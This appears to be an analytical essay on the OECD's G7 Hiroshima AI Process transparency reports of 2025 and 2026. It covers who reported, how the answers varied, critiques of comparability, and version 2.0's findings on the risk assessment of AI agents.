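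Two people from AI companies also had doubts. Sara Hooker, then vice-president of research at the Canadian developer Cohere, questioned the long-term usefulness of voluntary commitments. Cohere had written mainly about privacy, security and languages, while other companies concentrated on more distant dangers, and she wished policymakers luck in reconciling the answers. Because the answers differed in this way, she thought the OECD's standard questions were a step forward. Peter Sarlin, co-founder of the Finnish company Silo AI, thought voluntary commitments could be useful until legislation arrived, but complained that they added to the demands on developers' time.

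Version 2.0 partly meets Hooker's concern by making companies respond to the same options as well as the same questions. Soder's concern is harder to meet within a voluntary scheme. If the OECD required precise commitments and checked them, companies with something to hide could stop reporting, and under the present rules they would lose only their place on the brand page. A law can require companies to answer and give a regulator the power to check their answers, although the regulator would need enough skilled staff.

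## What did the reports disclose, and how much can a reader learn from them?

Organisations published 25 reports in 2025 and another 35 by the end of November 2026. A reader can learn which risks companies say they look for and how they organise their testing, but very little about how well the testing works. It was also hard to compare companies under version 1, though version 2.0 has made this somewhat easier.

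### Who reported in 2025

Published totals for the first year differ because people counted at different times. The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. TELUS Digital, a Canadian IT services company, followed in May, and the OECD analysed the resulting 20 reports in September. Milestone, Amazon, Hitachi and ABEJA reported in October and November, and Bogen and colleagues studied the 24 reports available by then. The Indian company Infosys reported last, on 29 December, so the OECD lists 25 reports for the year.

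The companies that pledged to report when the OECD launched the framework have a good record, given that nobody could enforce the pledge. All 13 reported in 2025, although Amazon took until the end of October.

Of the 24 reporting organisations that Bogen and colleagues counted, 18 had at least 250 employees, three had between 50 and 249, and three had fewer than ten. Not all were obvious candidates for a code about advanced AI. Fayston Preparatory School in South Korea, for example, submitted a 14-page report.

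Meta, xAI and Mistral AI were the most important Western developers that did not report. Meta and Mistral had served on the framework's task force. Bogen and colleagues found that fewer than half of the task force's members reported. Meta and Mistral were also known for releasing models that anyone can download and modify. A developer cannot withdraw such a model once it is out, so their answers on managing risk after release would have been especially useful. No Chinese developer reported either.

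### Four answers to one question

Organisations gave very different answers to the first question in version 1 of the questionnaire, which is about how they classify AI risks.

Microsoft's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) was the longest of the year, at 60 pages, and has several hundred words on this question alone. Microsoft tracks three dangerous capabilities in its most powerful models: helping someone build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, helping with highly destructive cyberattacks, and doing expert-level work autonomously, including AI research. Microsoft may release a model with appropriate safeguards if it rates the risk as low or medium. A model rated high or critical gets further review and stronger protections before release. Microsoft promises to pause development and deployment if it cannot reduce a risk enough.

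Microsoft also classifies uses of AI. For example, its staff must notify a central office about "sensitive uses", which could affect someone's physical safety, human rights or chances in life.

This answer is useful because a reader learns what Microsoft worries about and what it has promised to do. But Microsoft does not explain in the report what separates a medium risk from a high one. It counts a model as having a dangerous weapons capability if the model gives "significant" help, and leaves the details to a separate document.

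Anthropic's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) is ten pages long. Anthropic answered the same question with one sentence, which refers readers to the "Risk Identification" section of its website. More than 30 of its 39 answers only refer readers elsewhere. Anthropic answered all five parts of the question on security in a single sentence.

Anthropic did answer a few questions directly. All new staff learn about its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing dangerous capabilities. It has also signed an agreement to share threat information with other members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

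The pages linked from a short report may contain plenty of detail, so brevity is not necessarily a sign of secrecy. But a company can change its website at any time. Someone who follows one of these links in late 2026 may not find what Anthropic had published in April 2025, so the report is a poor record of the company's practices at that date. Bogen and colleagues recommend that organisations copy the relevant text into their answers.

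Smaller firms tended to borrow their definitions of risk. KYP.ai is a medium-sized German company, and its 27-page *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) uses a definition from the American standards agency NIST, in which risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Data Privacy and AI is a German consultancy with fewer than ten employees. Its nine-page *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) describes how the firm first checks whether the law forbids the intended use of an AI system, and classifies systems by the risk categories in the EU's AI Act.

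All four answers are reasonable responses to a vague question. One is a list of dangerous capabilities, one a web link, one a general formula and one a set of legal categories, so a reader comparing them cannot tell from them which organisation would accept the most risk.

A report's length is also an unreliable guide to how much the organisation disclosed. TELUS Digital submitted 43 pages, more than any other organisation except Microsoft, but marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems.

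### What the reports reveal about practice

In the OECD's *How are AI developers managing risks*, the broadest account of what companies disclosed, Perset and Fialho Esposito looked for patterns in the first 20 reports. They found that larger developers tend to have more advanced ways of assessing risks to society, according to MLex's *Larger AI developers have more advanced risk assessments, OECD says* (2025). Smaller developers concentrate on specific risks and often share information in contracts with clients. The public does not see those contracts, so small firms may tell their clients more than their reports suggest.

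Many organisations also attack their own systems to find weaknesses, and use AI tools to help, according to the OECD press release *OECD finds growing transparency efforts among leading AI developers*, republished by EACCNY, a transatlantic business chamber. Microsoft described in some detail a method in which one AI model plays a hostile user and talks to the system under test, and another grades the responses. Microsoft then compares the AI's grades with those of human reviewers and adjusts the grading instructions. In 2024 it extended these tests to election information and to the copying of protected material such as song lyrics.

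The code also calls for watermarks or other ways of recognising AI-generated content, but the OECD found little use of them beyond some large firms. Microsoft, one of those firms, attaches a digital record of origin to every image made with its Bing Image Creator.

The OECD found that companies increasingly see the value of telling others how they manage risk. This finding concerns attitudes, and it comes from organisations that volunteered to publish a report, so it presumably leaves out companies that saw no value in sharing.

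The OECD's analysis, by Perset and Fialho Esposito, relies on what companies wrote about themselves, which the OECD does not verify. Large companies have policy staff who can describe their procedures well, which could explain some of the difference between large and small firms. In *A hint of an AI 'Brussels effect'*, Hersey (2025) noted that the reports varied widely and attributed this partly to the unstructured form. Hersey also noted that organisations often cited EU legislation as an influence on their AI governance.

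### Why the reports are hard to compare

Bogen and colleagues carried out the most critical study of the first year, for Brookings and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights group. They read all 24 reports then available, surveyed people who work on AI, and interviewed some of the framework's designers, company staff and civil society representatives.

They found that organisations differed in what they described. Thirteen wrote about company-wide policies, ten mixed these with information about specific models, and one wrote mainly about models. Eight answered primarily as developers and six as deployers, while the other ten took a mixed or different approach. Companies had told the OECD that they were unsure which of these it wanted.

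About a third of the organisations relied heavily on links, as Anthropic did. Bogen and colleagues noticed that some large developers, which face the most public scrutiny and have the most capacity to answer, gave less detail than they could have, preferring to direct readers to documents they had written and arranged themselves. Telecommunications and IT companies described their ethics committees and legal reviews thoroughly but wrote little about dangers specific to advanced AI.

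Two omissions make it especially hard to judge whether a company's safety work is any good:

- **Results:** Organisations described their tests but rarely gave error rates, benchmark scores or other figures that would show how well their safeguards performed.
- **Timing:** Most did not clearly separate what they already did from what they were planning or trying out.

Microsoft's answers on testing illustrate the first problem. It reported that developers had copied one of its open-source testing tools more than 200 times, which measures the tool's popularity but not how often Microsoft's own models failed a test. It did better on the second problem, using words such as "looking ahead" to introduce planned improvements. Microsoft also acknowledged that many widely used benchmarks are poor guides to how a system will behave in real use, but this is a weak reason to leave out results that could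 be published with a careful explanation.

Bogen and colleagues recruited survey respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, so the 110 responses do not represent the views of the wider public or even the AI industry. Researchers were the largest group. About half of respondents knew of the framework but not in detail, and awareness is probably lower among people who do not follow AI policy.

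The study also has industry ties, which it discloses. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and Joshua Meltzer, one of the study's ten authors, had joined Amazon Web Services by the time it came out. Brookings states that donations did not influence the findings. The study's main criticisms concern the reports themselves, which anyone can check, and are unflattering to large developers.

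### Is the flexibility worth the cost?

Defenders of the open format usually argue that it let very different organisations take part. A cloud company, a telecoms operator and a two-person consultancy cannot all answer detailed questions about training a model. Bogen and colleagues partly accept this argument. They think a rigid form could have been impossible for some organisations to complete and misleading for others.

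But the flexible form did not attract many small firms. Some people told Bogen and colleagues that the flexibility may even have put companies off, because they had to decide what to include and how to present it. A large company can give that job to its policy department, while in a small one the person writing the report may also be running the business.

A second plausible defence is that writing a report benefits the company even if nobody outside reads it. Staff have to agree on who is responsible for what, gather scattered policies and notice gaps. The University of Tokyo's *Transparency Report for AI Governance Handbook* (2026) takes a similar view, and argues that AI governance needs managers, engineers, lawyers and frontline staff to work together.

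The evidence for this benefit is thin because it comes mostly from the organisations themselves. Bogen and colleagues asked survey respondents who had submitted reports whether the process had encouraged internal policy changes, but did not publish a count of their answers. A company could also get most of this benefit from a private questionnaire, so the case for publishing the reports has to rest on what outsiders can learn from them.

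University of Tokyo researchers proposed a system for scoring the reports, which would make them easier to compare. They had interviewed 11 reporting organisations, mostly Japanese companies along with four American ones, and then held a consultation meeting. According to Bogen and colleagues, the organisations had various motives for taking part, worried about how to balance flexibility with standardisation, and objected to being scored or ranked.

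The companies had an interest in opposing scores, since a low one would be embarrassing. Bogen and colleagues similarly argue that companies may resist any comparison that would expose gaps in their practices. But there is also a good argument against scoring these reports. Since nobody verifies the answers, scores would reward companies for writing well and claiming a lot, and penalise them for admitting problems. It would also be unfair to mark down a deployer for saying little about model training.

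The Tokyo interviews cannot show whether scores would drive companies away, because the researchers spoke only to organisations that had already chosen to report. Bogen and colleagues suggest milder measures: readers should be able to filter reports by an organisation's size and role, and civil society groups could find a way to recognise companies with good reports and strong governance. Such recognition would resemble a ranking, but outsiders would run it and companies could not veto it.

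### Did version 2.0 help?

OECD (2026) announced at the launch of version 2.0 that participants provide "comparable information on their AI practices". The new version has at least attracted more of them. Organisations submitted 31 reports between June and September 2026, and four more appeared in November:

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 (to 30 November) |
|---|---|---|
| France | 0 | 10 |
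| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Luxembourg | 0 | 1 |
| Denmark | 1 | 0 |
| Israel | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **25** | **35** |

French organisations account for the whole increase, so recruitment by France as G7 host probably mattered at least as much as the shorter form. No organisation from Britain or Italy reported in either year.

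Of the first 31 organisations to use version 2.0, 16 had reported before and 15 were new. The newcomers include the Paris transport operator RATP, the freelance marketplace Malt and the legal research company Jus Mundi. They fit the OECD's aim of reaching beyond the companies that build large models.

Pledges have been a poorer guide to which organisations would report than they were in 2025. In May, the OECD published the names of more than 50 organisations that had promised to use the new version (OECD, 2026). Only about 20 of them had reported by the end of November, and Amazon, Mistral AI and SoftBank were among those that had not. The OECD originally asked for reports by 1 September, but its next full analysis will include those submitted by 15 January 2027.

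Most of the leading American developers reported again. OpenAI and Microsoft had pledged to, and Anthropic reported without appearing on the May list. Google seems to have filed a new report. Cohere reported for the first time. Meta and xAI have neither pledged nor reported.

The best evidence on the content of the new reports concerns AI agents. OECD staff looked at the 26 organisations that build or deploy them, from a few internal research tools to features across thousands of product releases. Of those 26:

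- 20 report specific practices for identifying the risks of agents;
- 16 describe how they cover agents in managing risk over a system's life;
- 8 assess the whole system, including the tools, data and other software that an agent can reach.

More than two-thirds of the organisations with agents did not describe an assessment of the whole system. Testing the model alone is not enough, because a model that is harmless in a chat window can do damage if it has access to a company's email or payments. Even a small organisation can assess the whole system. One firm with fewer than ten employees examines which tools each agent can reach and "what it could do without human action".

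Such figures would have been hard to produce from the 2025 reports, so in this respect the new form works better. But the figures only show what organisations reported. An organisation that did not describe a whole-system assessment may still carry one out, and one that did may do it badly. The analysis also comes from the organisation that runs the framework, and no outside researchers appear to have published a study of the 2026 reports yet.

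The revision also makes it harder to follow a company over time. Sixteen organisations have now reported under both versions, but the OECD rewrote many of the questions, so an answer may differ in 2026 only because the question changed. Bogen and colleagues had recommended a stable core of questions, plus other parts that the OECD could update. If the OECD leaves most of version 2.0 unchanged, the next round of reports will be the first that readers can compare question by question with the round before.

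Microsoft, which helped to develop version 2.0, argues that nobody can properly assess progress while each organisation measures AI risks in its own way, according to IT Brief Australia. Tick boxes cannot solve this problem. Microsoft is working with MLCommons, an industry consortium, on common tests of how reliably AI systems behave, for example when users try to get around their safeguards. If companies used the same tests and published the scores in their Hiroshima reports, readers could compare how well the companies' safeguards work.
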